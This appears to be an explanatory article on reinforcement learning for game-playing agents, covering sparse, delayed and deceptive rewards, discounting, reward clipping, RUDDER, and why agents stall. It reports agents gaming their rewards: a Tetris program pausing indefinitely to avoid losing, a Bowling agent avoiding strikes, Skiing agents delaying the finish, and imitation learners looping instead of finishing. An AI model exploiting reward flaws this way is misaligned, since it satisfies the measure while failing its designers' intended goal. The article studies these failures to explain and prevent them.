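# Sparse rewards and stalling in game-playing reinforcement learning agents

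## How a video game becomes a reinforcement learning problem

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays old Nintendo games. In Tetris, it paused the game just before the piece that would have made it lose, and left it paused. The program searched for promising button presses and did not use reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning agents have picked up similar habits. Some wait, hide or go in circles where a person would play on, and others never learn to play at all.

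Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment such as a game and receives a numerical reward after each step. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Nobody shows the agent how to play, so any explanation of its odd habits has to begin with where the reward comes from.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

Pong, a table tennis game with two paddles and a ball, is a simple example. In the Atari 2600 version, the agent moves one paddle and the game's code moves the other. At each step the agent receives an observation, which is the picture on the screen, 210 pixels high and 160 wide, and chooses an action. The Farama Foundation, which maintains much of the software for such experiments, lists six actions for Pong: do nothing, fire, right, left, right with fire, and left with fire. The agent then receives a reward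 and the next picture. The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 on all other steps, which are the great majority. An episode is one full game, from the opening serve until one side has 21 points.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. The network often outputs a probability for each action, say 70% for left and 30% for right, and the software picks a move at random according to those probabilities.

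Atari games keep a score but don't define a reward. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) presents software that runs the games on an emulator (a program that imitates the console), reads the score, and detects the end of the game. The reward is typically the change in score from one frame to the next. Other environments follow the same pattern. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) presents a library in which two commands are enough to run any game. "Reset" starts an episode, and "step" carries out an action and returns its consequences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Gymnasium the standard interface for many environments.

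The agent observes less than the full state of the game. A single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so experimenters commonly feed the network several recent frames at once. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026), a typical recent Atari experiment, uses four, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Experimenters also let the agent choose actions less often than the console draws frames, which it does 60 times a second. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), the agent chose an action on every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, and the software repeated it in between. Space Invaders needed a different setting because its blinking lasers were invisible on every fourth frame.

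### Return, discounting and value

An action in Pong can earn its point a second or more later, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to whether the action was any good. Learning methods look instead at the return, the sum of all rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards from that step onwards are $r_1$, $r_2$, $r_3$ and so on, the discounted return is

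$$G=r_1+\gamma\,r_2+\gamma^2\,r_3+\cdots$$

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. Take an episode of three steps, the end of a rally that the agent wins, with rewards 0, 0 and +1, and let γ be 0.9. From the first step the return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. From the second step it is 0.9, and from the third it is 1. Each of these equals the next reward plus γ times the return one step later, a relation on which many learning methods rest.

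If the agent had missed the ball, the three returns would have been −0.81, −0.9 and −1, because discounting shrinks distant losses by the same factor as distant gains.

How far ahead the agent effectively looks depends on γ and on the length of a step. At 15 decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a common choice, a point scored ten seconds from now is multiplied by about 0.22, and a point scored a minute from now by about 0.0001. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in a game that never ends. A reward of 1 on every step then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

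The value function gives the average return the agent would get from a given situation if it kept to its current policy. If an episode is a single rally, the value is close to +1 when the ball is about to pass the opponent and close to −1 when the agent can no longer reach it. The agent has to estimate these values from play.

### How a reward changes behaviour

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent plays for a while, the software computes the return that followed each action, and training makes actions with a high return more probable and those with a low return less so. (The gradient gives the direction in which to change each of the network's parameters.) Suppose the agent plays 100 rallies of 50 decisions each and wins ten. In the simplest version, all 500 decisions in the won rallies become a little more likely and all 4,500 in the lost ones a little less. This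 wrongly makes a good save less likely if the agent later lost the rally. But good saves occur more often in rallies that the agent wins, so the errors tend to average out over thousands of rallies. Most implementations also subtract an estimate of the usual return, so that only a better result than expected makes an action more likely. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient method.

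Value-based methods such as DQN train a network to estimate the return that will follow each action in each situation, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After every step, training updates the estimate for the action taken, using the reward received and the best estimate in the next situation. Suppose the estimate for moving left is 0.50, the move brings a reward of 0, and the best action in the next situation has an estimate of 0.80. With γ = 0.9, the move now looks worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so training moves its estimate part of the way from 0.50 towards 0.72. In the simplest form of the method, winning a point therefore raises the estimate for the last action before it. A later visit raises the estimate for the action before that, and so on backwards through the rally.

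Neither policy-gradient nor value-based methods can learn the value of something the agent never does. If a Pong agent always stays in the corner, it never receives a return for leaving, so there is nothing to reinforce or correct. Both kinds of method therefore need some randomness. A policy-gradient agent already has it because it draws its moves from probabilities. Value-based agents usually act at random some fraction of the time, called epsilon. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* started with completely random play, steadily lowered epsilon to one action in ten over the first million frames, and kept it there. In Pong, an agent moving at random sometimes hits the ball, so learning can start. When an agent's random play seldom or never reaches a reward, the reward is sparse, and learning may not start at all.

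### Score, result, reward and goal

Four things in this field have similar names. The score is the number on the screen. The result, in games that have one, is a win or a loss. The training reward is the number the experimenter's code passes to the learning method. The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to do, and it may not appear anywhere in the code.

In Pong, maximising points and winning games are nearly the same goal. Two games won 21–19 bring a total reward of +4, while one game won 21–0 and another lost 20–21 bring +20, so an agent that maximises points may win fewer games than it could. The reward can also depend on things other than scoring. In the two-player version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page, a player who does not serve within two seconds receives −1, which is meant to stop either side from holding up the game indefinitely. The opponent receives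 nothing in return, so the two players' rewards no longer sum to zero.

Atari games score on very different scales, and a learning method tuned for single points behaves badly when points come in thousands. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore set every positive reward to +1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, a step called clipping. This allowed it to use one learning rate for all seven of its games, but the paper noted that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) gives the example of rewards of 1 and 1,000, which look identical to the agent even though they may come from very different states of the game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) mentions another adjustment, in which agents divide every reward by the size of the first one they receive,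 assuming that the first is typical.

Clipping rewards can teach an agent to play badly. In Bowling, according to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), the best possible play, ten strikes in a row, leads to a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1. Knocking the pins down one at a time earns a reward of 1 repeatedly, so the agent learns to avoid strikes and spares. It collects a high training reward while scoring poorly in the game. Clipping is still in use. *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, for example, trains on clipped rewards and reports the raw game score. The raw score is the right one to report because training reward can rise without the agent getting better at the game.

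In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) offer two rewards for agents learning to play StarCraft II, a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. The first is +1, 0 or −1 for a win, a tie or a loss, and arrives only when the game ends, after anything from a few minutes to an hour. They call it "the real reward that we care about". The second is the change in a running score from Blizzard, the game's maker, which adds up a player's resources, upgrades, and surviving units and buildings. It arrives far more often and is easier to learn from, but it is further from the goal of winning, with which it correlates "to some extent". Mining raises the running score and losing soldiers lowers it, so an agent could do well for a long time by mining and never attacking.

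### Two ways for an episode to end

An episode terminates when the game ends, because somebody has won or the last life is gone. It is truncated when the experimenter cuts it off, normally after a fixed number of steps. Bellemare and colleagues truncated any episode that reached 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play at normal speed. Some limit is necessary because an agent could, they note, play Tennis indefinitely by refusing to serve. The Farama Foundation likewise warns that some Atari games, including Breakout, do not start until the agent presses fire.

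Termination and truncation look alike from outside, and Gymnasium's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate them. After termination there are no more rewards, so the value of what follows is exactly 0. Ending the game this way is bad for the agent if there are still points to win, and good if only penalties remain. After truncation the game could have gone on, so the learning method should use its estimate of what the agent would still have earned. Suppose the clock runs out in Pong just as the ball is slipping past the opponent, in a position with a value of 0.9. If the software reports this as a termination, training pulls the estimates for the moves that led there towards 0, even though the agent was about to score.

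Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the best policy may be to take the last bend so fast that the car would crash just beyond the line, since the episode ends before the crash can happen. If crossing the line truncates the episode instead, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slower over those laps.

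Programmers can still get this wrong when games restart automatically, as they do when many copies run side by side. The picture returned after the last step then belongs to the next episode. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a library, stores the final picture of the old episode separately, so that the estimate after a cut-off is based on that picture.

### What an emulator allows

An emulator can run a game faster than real time and undo moves, which a person at a console cannot do. The Arcade Learning Environment runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times normal speed, so a five-minute game can take three seconds. It can also save the complete state of the console and restore it later, as often as the experimenter likes.

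Murphy's program depended on being able to return to a saved state. It kept about 40 candidate sequences of future button presses, played them out from a saved state, committed to the ten frames that seemed to lead to the best outcomes, and then repeated the process. Bellemare and colleagues compared search from saved states with learning. In the game Asterix, their better search method averaged 290,700 points and their best learning agent averaged 987, though the search took about 15 seconds to choose each action. Learning agents normally cannot return to a saved state. They play from the start, and the effects of their mistakes last until the next reset.

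The Atari 2600 is also deterministic, so the same inputs from the same starting state always produce the same game. An agent could in principle score well by memorising one long sequence of moves, without reacting to the screen. Experimenters therefore add randomness. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* begins each episode with up to 30 steps of doing nothing and, with probability 0.25, repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen.

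Finally, the interface determines which buttons an agent can press. A Nintendo controller has eight, including Start, which pauses the game. Murphy's program built its moves from a recording of a human player who had pressed Start to get through the menus, so it could pause whenever its search selected that move. The Arcade Learning Environment offers 18 actions, the nine joystick positions with and without the fire button. None is a pause button, so an Atari agent can delay the end of a game only with moves that the game itself permits.

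## Sparse, delayed and deceptive rewards

People who train game-playing agents often call any reward that is hard to learn from "sparse", but the term covers three different problems. The agent may never reach the reward, it may receive the reward too late to connect it with the actions that earned it, or smaller rewards may lead it in the wrong direction. A method that solves one of these problems may not help with another.

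A reward is sparse if the agent's current behaviour seldom or never reaches it, so sparseness depends on the agent as well as the game. A reward that an agent never reaches early in training may come every minute once the agent has partly learned to play. A reward is delayed if it arrives many steps after the actions that earned it, and deceptive if its early signals lead away from the best policy.

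A reward can be sparse, delayed or deceptive without being the other two. If a machine has ten million buttons and only one gives a reward, which arrives at once, the reward is sparse but not delayed or deceptive. In a long war game between two equally good players, with a reward only for the result, each player wins about half the games. The reward is therefore not sparse, but it may come thousands of steps after the move that decided the game. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) describes versions of Tennis, Breakout and Pac-Man that delay the reward by giving the whole score at the end of the game. According to the paper, this does not change the optimisation problem, but that is strictly true only without discounting.

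Rewards can be deceptive without being sparse or delayed. For example, an agent might play a game in which it presses left or right twice and receives a reward immediately after the second press. Starting with left always gives 2, right followed by right gives 10, and right followed by left gives −20. Random play produces each sequence a quarter of the time, so the agent sees every reward often. But starting with right gives −5 on average, so training at first makes the agent less likely to do it. The agent can still recover if it quickly learns which second press is better, but if it gives up on right too soon, it settles for 2.

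Real games combine these problems. Ms. Pac-Man gives small, frequent rewards for eating pellets, but the largest rewards come only from making several ghosts edible and then eating them (Torrey, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration*). An agent can score fairly well by eating pellets and never discover the larger rewards for eating ghosts.

In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) built a small test called Trace-Back, in which rewards are both delayed and deceptive. The agent makes 20 moves on a grid, and only the first two affect its score. If it moves up and then right, it loses 50 points on the second move but gains 150 at the end, a net gain of 100. With any other opening, it gains 50 points on the second move and nothing afterwards. Random play finds the better opening about once in 16 episodes, so the reward is not sparse.

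Whether the quick 50 points are a trap depends on the discount factor. The 150 points come 18 steps later, so the good opening is better only if −50 + 150γ¹⁸ is more than 50, which requires γ above about 0.978. The test used γ = 1. For an agent trained with γ = 0.97, taking the 50 points is the best policy, so extra training would not teach it to choose the other opening.

### Why counting rewards misleads

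The usual measure of sparseness is the share of steps that bring a reward. Hare's master's thesis, *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), calls a reward signal sparse when most of the rewards received are not positive. Nearly every Atari game meets this definition. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists three of them as tasks with sparse rewards and reports a non-zero reward on 1.36% of steps in Pong (about 22 of 1,634), 3.59% in Space Invaders and 4.37% in Breakout.

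Pong is nevertheless one of the easier Atari games. Arjona-Medina and colleagues' baseline PPO agent finished training with an average score of 21, the maximum. Every rally ends in a point, and an agent playing at random sometimes hits the ball. How hard a game is to learn depends on how likely the agent's current policy is to reach a reward that its actions affect, which the share of rewarded steps does not measure.

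The measure can also make a sparse reward look dense. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) add the same positive constant to the reward on every step of any sparse-reward game. Every step then brings a reward, but the game is exactly as hard to learn as before. Taxi, a standard exercise in which a cab on a five-by-five grid must deliver a passenger, is close to a real example. It gives −1 for every action and +20 for the delivery. Every step has a reward, but Torrey still counts Taxi as a sparse-reward task, which seems right.

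The argument about the constant holds only if all episodes have the same length. If reaching the goal ends the episode, a constant bonus rewards the agent for every step it takes without reaching the goal. Adding the bonus then changes the best policy, and may make it stalling.

Arumugam and colleagues propose measuring information instead. For each situation the agent visits, they compare the returns that follow one particular action with the returns that follow from that situation in general. Averaged over the agent's play, the difference between the two distributions is

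$$I(A;Z\mid S)=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p(Z\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(Z\mid s)\big)\big]$$

where Z is the return and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far apart two distributions are. If the quantity is close to zero for every policy with which the agent might start, the game is "information-sparse". The agent's choices then reveal almost nothing about the return, however many rewards arrive. A Pong agent that loses every point no matter what it does is in this position too, although it receives a −1 every few seconds.

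In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) adopt the measure but take the maximum over all policies rather than over the initial ones. An agent whose policy already gets most of a long combination right learns a great deal from its last choice, so a combination lock would hardly count as sparse under this version, even though an untrained agent has almost no chance of opening it.

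### Rewards that the agent never reaches

To open the lock, an agent must make n correct choices in a row, each from five options. The one correct combination gives a reward of 1, and all others give 0, with no hint about how many choices were right. Random play succeeds once in 5ⁿ tries on average, which is 3,125 tries for n = 5, about 9.8 million for n = 10, and about 95 trillion for n = 20. If the agent makes 15 choices per second of game time and the emulator runs at a hundred times normal speed, the ten-choice lock takes about 18 hours to open and the twenty-choice lock about 40,000 years.

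The agent learns nothing in the meantime. If every return is 0, a policy-gradient method leaves every probability as it was, even if it subtracts the usual return, which is 0 as well. In a value-based method, estimates that start at 0 stay at 0. So the ten-millionth try is as random as the first. It would be no better to charge the agent 1 point for each failure, since all failures would still look alike. (Language models trained on problems that every attempt in a batch fails get stuck in the same way.)

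Small changes to the reward would make the lock much easier to learn. If the lock gave a point for each right choice as it was made, the agent would need about five tries per choice, or 50 for a ten-choice lock instead of 9.8 million. If it gave the total at the end instead, the reward would be delayed but no longer sparse, because every try would still give the agent information about its choices.

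Most games are easier than the lock because many different sequences of moves lead to the same place. Montezuma's Revenge is the standard example of an Atari game whose rewards are still too hard to reach. In its first room, the player's character must climb down and around to fetch a key, then get to a door, without falling off a platform or touching a rolling skull. The only rewards are 100 points for the key and 300 for leaving the room. Torrey says the task takes several hundred carefully chosen actions and that the only workable path to the key nearly circles the room.

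The original deep Q-learning system, which mastered many other Atari games, did not learn to complete this room. The PPO agent of Arjona-Medina and colleagues also failed, scoring 0 after 200 million frames of training. These results date from 2018 or earlier. Later agents got much further, many with the help of bonuses for reaching new places, but the earlier results still illustrate what happens without such help. A person who sees a key and a door can guess what to do before pressing anything, whereas an agent that starts from pixels and random moves first has to reach the key by chance.

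### Rewards that come late

After reaching the key once, the agent still has to work out which of several hundred actions got it there. This is the credit assignment problem. Pignatelli and colleagues describe it as learning to associate actions with distant outcomes, and trace it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. The problem arises even when rewards are plentiful.

One difficulty with delayed rewards is noise from other rewards. Suppose the first action of an episode decides whether the agent gets an extra point at the end, and every later step adds an unrelated random reward with a standard deviation of 1. In a ten-step episode, the random part of the return has a standard deviation of about 3, so the agent needs roughly 80 tries of each action before a one-point difference in average return equals two standard errors. In a 1,000-step episode, the standard deviation is about 32 and the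 agent needs roughly 8,000 tries of each.

Value-based methods that pass a reward back one step at a time avoid much of this noise, but their estimates for earlier actions are wrong until the reward information reaches them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct such an error can grow exponentially with the number of steps the reward is delayed.

Many methods speed up learning by giving most of the credit for an outcome to the most recent actions. This is reasonable when a paddle hits a ball, but not when an early decision determines the result. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish two such situations. In the first, the early action leads to a reward only if the right actions follow, as when an agent collects a key and must later open a door with it. In the second, later actions have little influence, and the agent has to learn to ignore everything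 between the early action and the outcome. Crediting recent actions in this case reinforces habits that had nothing to do with the result.

Discounting also makes distant rewards harder to learn from. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away shrinks to about 0.00004 of its size, so 10,000 points at that distance are worth less than half a point now. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the factor to 0.37, but the agent then has to learn from returns that include the noise of a thousand steps.

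Researchers do not agree on how to measure delay. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023) proposes a "credit assignment length", measured forward from an action to the later rewards it influences. A task's credit assignment length is the shortest that any of its best policies requires. This measure at least separates the distance to a reward from the difficulty of finding it.

### A model in which delay hardly matters

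In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) test whether learning suffers more when a reward is hard to hit or when it comes late, using a model simple enough to solve with equations. An agent has to catch a target that may be moving. It receives some information about the target, then commits to a sequence of velocities that determines where it ends up. The agent earns a bonus for ending close to the target, and the bonus falls off with distance in a bell curve. It also receives a small penalty for effort at each step. The agent learns with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method.

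They use "spatial sparsity" to mean that the bell curve is narrow, so few actions earn a high reward. They use "temporal sparsity" to mean that the agent gets most of its reward for a whole sequence of actions instead of for single ones, which is similar to delayed reward. They stress that either kind can occur without the other.

In the plainest version, where the target is always in the same place, spatial sparsity is ruinous. Let d be the distance between the target and the place where the agent ends up on average at the start of training. The unit of distance is the effective size of the target, which combines the width of the bell curve with the random scatter in the agent's own moves. For an agent that starts some way off, the time needed to learn grows as

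$$t_* \propto \frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

By this formula, starting six units away instead of four makes learning nearly 10,000 times slower. As with the lock, this is because the pull towards the target is proportional to the chance of hitting it, and that chance is close to zero when the agent starts far away. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent can miss.

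The number of steps in the episode, by contrast, is not part of the formula. Temporal sparsity has a milder effect. The agent first learns to reach the target by a crooked route, then straightens its path to save effort. The second phase can be slower, but the remaining error still shrinks exponentially.

The paper also shows a way to avoid the slowdown. If the agent varies its moves widely when it is far from the target and less as it gets closer, the learning time grows only with the cube of the initial distance. When the target's position varies a lot from episode to episode, training produces a similar effect on its own. The agent's endpoints temporarily become more spread out, and it hits the target more often.

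It is doubtful how much of this carries over to games, and Vastola and Rajan do not claim that it holds everywhere. Their agent chooses all its moves in advance and cannot react to what happens, whereas a game player's early moves change the situations it meets later. Their agent also has separate parameters for each time step, while a real agent uses one network throughout.

Two further assumptions, explained in an appendix, affect the result about delay. First, the learning rate is so small and the episodes so many that all randomness in the updates averages out, which removes the noise that makes late rewards hard to learn from. Second, the learning rate is scaled up in proportion to the number of steps. Without this, the agent would learn more slowly in longer episodes. The model also doesn't discount rewards. So the result about spatial sparsity looks solid, and it agrees with the lock.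 The result about temporal sparsity shows only that delay need not cause an exponential slowdown when feedback is noiseless and undiscounted, not that delay is harmless.

### Skiing

Delayed rewards seriously hinder learning in the Atari game Skiing. The player steers downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. The game applies all these penalties at the finish, and *Read and Reap the Rewards* counts Skiing among the hardest Atari games because of this delay. An agent that reaches the bottom always receives its penalties, so they are not sparse like the reward for the key in Montezuma's Revenge. But the total does not show which gates the agent missed or what it should have done at them.

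According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), γ has to be at least about 0.998 (1 − 1/500) for learning to work in this game. At 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its size. The paper describes a vicious circle when γ is too small. Discounting shrinks distant losses, so the agent prefers to stall and delay the penalty at the finish. This makes episodes longer and moves the penalty further from the gates, so learning requires an even larger γ.

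Clipping rewards during training makes the problem worse. Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, does this, which makes Skiing impossible for it to learn, according to the same paper. Clipping turns a final penalty of any size into −1, so the agent receives the same penalty for missing every gate as for missing one.

### Paying a late reward early

One reply to delay is to pay the reward earlier. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards". It uses an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, which reads an episode step by step and at every step predicts the total return. Training compares the predictions with what finished episodes really paid. The agent's new reward at each step is the change in the prediction:

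$$r_t = \hat g_t - \hat g_{t-1}$$

Suppose a game gives 1 point for opening a door, which requires a key. The agent currently succeeds in one episode out of ten, so the network predicts 0.1 at the start. The prediction rises to 0.6 when the agent picks up the key and to 1 when the door opens. The agent therefore receives 0.1 at the start, 0.5 for the key and 0.4 for the door, which add up to the original point. If it loses the key on the way, the prediction drops to 0 and the agent immediately receives −0.6.

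A correction at the end of each episode makes up for any error left in the final prediction, so the episode's total reward is the same as before. Without discounting, the best policies also stay the same, even if the network's predictions are poor. Good predictions speed up learning because the agent no longer has to wait for an action's consequences to find out what it was worth. In the ideal case, the agent's expected future reward is always zero, and the value of an action is its average immediate reward.

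On Trace-Back, the test with the misleading 50 points, RUDDER needed about 1,050 episodes on average to learn the task with a delay of 20 steps. Q(λ), a standard method that passes credit back over several steps, needed about 187,000. With a delay of 25 steps, RUDDER needed about 1,240 episodes. SARSA(λ), another standard method, needed about 273,000 episodes with the 20-step delay and 454,000 with the 25-step delay.

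Results on Atari were more mixed. "RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" compares PPO agents trained with and without RUDDER on 52 games, using 200 million frames per game and three random seeds. The final score was higher with RUDDER in 29 of the 52 games. The gains were large in Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which the paper identifies as games with delayed rewards.

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
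|---|---:|---:|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 |
| Breakout | 430 | 352 |
| Hero | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |
| Skiing | −29,977 | −29,978 |

The comparison is fairer than most because the plain PPO agent used the same exploration strategy and the same unclipped, rescaled rewards. In Bowling, the network learned to reward the agent for steering the ball towards the pins, well before the game awarded any points. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it rewarded the agent for surfacing to refill the oxygen supply.

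RUDDER failed in Hero because its network produced spurious rewards for events that did not matter, and in Breakout because the network learned too slowly to be useful. In Montezuma's Revenge, the problem was exploration. RUDDER divides up a return that the agent has already obtained, so it cannot help an agent that has only ever scored 0.

Skiing is more puzzling, because the method was designed for delayed rewards like the game's penalties. The paper does not explain the result. One possible reason is that, to save computing time, the network was trained on stretches of 512 steps instead of complete games. The penalty for missing a gate comes around 500 steps later, so many penalties would fall in a different stretch from the misses that caused them.

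*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) lists several later variants of this method. The simplest drops the prediction network and gives every step an equal share of the episode's return. This can work because steps that occur mostly in good episodes still receive a higher average share than steps that occur mostly in bad ones.

*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) applied a related idea to Skiing. Its agent keeps a memory of the states it has passed through and learns to explain each reward as a sum of contributions from the current state and earlier ones. It then receives a state's estimated contribution as soon as it reaches that state. In Skiing, the agent trained on these estimates alone, without the game's own rewards, and solved the game in under 1.5 billion steps. The RUDDER agents had trained for about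 50 million decisions on each game.

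## When delaying the end earns as much as finishing, or more

Stalling means postponing the end of the game, or any decisive move, without making progress towards the intended goal. A Skiing agent stalls when it puts off the finish to shrink its penalty. A player who retreats to gather strength for an attack also delays the end, but is not stalling, because the delay serves the goal.

Agents stall for three reasons. Delaying may earn more than finishing. It may earn the same, so training gives the agent no incentive to finish. Or finishing may earn more, but the agent has not discovered how to do it. These cases can look identical on the screen but need different fixes. More training or better exploration may stop the stalling if the agent has missed a better policy, but will only reinforce it if delaying earns more.

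We can tell the causes of stalling apart by working out what an agent would do if it maximised the same reward perfectly, with the same discount factor and the same rules for ending an episode. If it would stall, stalling earns more than finishing. If it could do either, the two earn the same. If it would finish, the real agent has failed to find a better policy. For simple rewards, this test takes only a little arithmetic.

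### The price of a delay

Suppose an agent faces a certain loss with a reward of −1 and can postpone it by k steps. The delay reduces the discounted penalty from 1 to γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the penalty falls to about 0.37 after 100 steps, so an agent that perfectly maximises discounted return delays the loss as long as it can. With γ = 1, delay doesn't change the penalty unless the agent can postpone the loss forever, in which case it never receives the penalty.

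Stalling can earn more than playing on even when the agent has a chance of winning. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the opponent is so strong that even the best play wins only 40% of games. Playing on earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, while stalling forever earns 0. An agent that perfectly maximises expected reward would therefore stall, and the incentive is stronger for an agent that hardly ever wins.

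Many environments pay a survival bonus, a small reward c for every step the agent stays alive. An agent that never finishes collects c/(1 − γ) in total. If a finish worth G lies n steps away, going there earns

$$c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^n G$$

and staying alive for ever earns more than this by

$$\gamma^n\left(\frac{c}{1-\gamma}-G\right)$$

Since γⁿ is positive, the distance to the finish changes how much better one option is than the other, but not which is better. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 per step, collected forever, is worth 10. An agent therefore does better to keep collecting the bonus if the finish is worth 8, even from one step away, and to head for the finish if it is worth 12, even from 100 steps away. Without discounting, even a tiny bonus eventually adds up to more than any prize. If an undiscounted game has a time limit, the best policy is to collect the bonus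 for as long as the agent can still finish in time.

Designers who want an agent to hurry often penalize it for every step, but the agent may then learn to end the game by dying. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.1, dying carries a penalty of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a reward of 5 is 200 steps away. The discounted step penalties total about 8.7 and the distant reward is worth only 0.67, so walking to it earns about −8. Standing still forever earns −10. Dying at once earns −1 and is the best policy unless the reward is within about 50 steps. Dying early isn't stalling, but the design mistake is similar, because the per-step reward outweighs the reward for achieving anything in the game.

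### Imitation learners that would not finish

Researchers in imitation learning have documented both mistakes. In adversarial imitation learning, the designers supply recordings of an expert instead of a reward. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that each move came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent earns more for moves with a high D. One common formula for its reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Because the agent gets no reward after an episode ends, this formula acts as an unintended survival bonus.

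*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) includes a worked example of a game with two squares and a goal. The expert steps from the first square to the second, then to the goal. The agent can also step back from the second square to the first. Suppose it does this once before finishing.

- The step back never occurs in the expert's recordings, so it earns about 0.
- The step from the first square to the second makes up half of the agent's moves and half of the expert's. The discriminator cannot tell them apart, D is 0.5, and the reward is about 0.30 (with logarithms to base 10).
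- The final step makes up a quarter of the agent's moves but half of the expert's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is about 0.48.

With γ = 0.99, the expert's route returns 0.77 and the route with the detour returns 1.06. The detour would lower the return only if the step to the second square earned less than about 2% of the final step's reward.

The problem also appeared with a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block or push one block next to another. People recorded 600 demonstrations in virtual reality, but the agent trained with the never-negative reward completely failed to imitate them.

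On other tasks the same bias helps. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that must stay upright while hopping forward. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, so every move earned the same reward and the demonstrations had no influence. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright is a large part of doing well on this task. Good results on Hopper are therefore a poor measure of how much an agent has learned from the expert.

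Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) show in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* how low γ would have to be to remove the incentive to stall. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives R for the expert's move and 0 for any other. One move from the end, the agent can finish and take R, or it can alternate wrong and right moves forever. Alternating earns R on every second move, for a total of γR/(1 − γ²), which is more than R whenever γ exceeds about 0.618 and almost 50R at γ = 0.99.

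They then trained agents on five small grid games, using 1,000 recordings of an expert. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey it first has to fetch a key and unlock a door. Episodes of the other three games can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of the four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or steps into lava. The table gives the share of 60 trials in which the agent completed the task.

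| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never negative, −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Never positive, log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Same negative reward for every move | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the ending | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign, log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

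With the never-negative reward, episodes ran to the time limit in all five games. An agent that maximised that reward perfectly would also run every episode to the time limit, so longer training would not have helped.

In one row of the table, the agent gets the same negative reward for every move and learns nothing from the expert, which isolates the effect of a step cost. This agent always solved Empty, where reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode early. In GoToDoor it headed for the nearest door, which is the target red door a quarter of the time. The paper's text gives its success rate there as 25%, but the table gives 38%. When the discriminator supplied the never-positive reward, the agent succeeded in at least 83% of trials, so in these games the incentive to end early did much less damage than the incentive to stay.

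Kostrikov and colleagues proposed the learned reward for the ending, which estimates what being in a finished episode is worth, so that finishing no longer means a sudden drop to zero. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of the method and attribute its weak results to its failure to distinguish a good ending from a bad one. Their preferred formula, in the last row, gives expert-like moves a positive reward and other moves a negative one, so that a wrong move cancels the gain from a right one.

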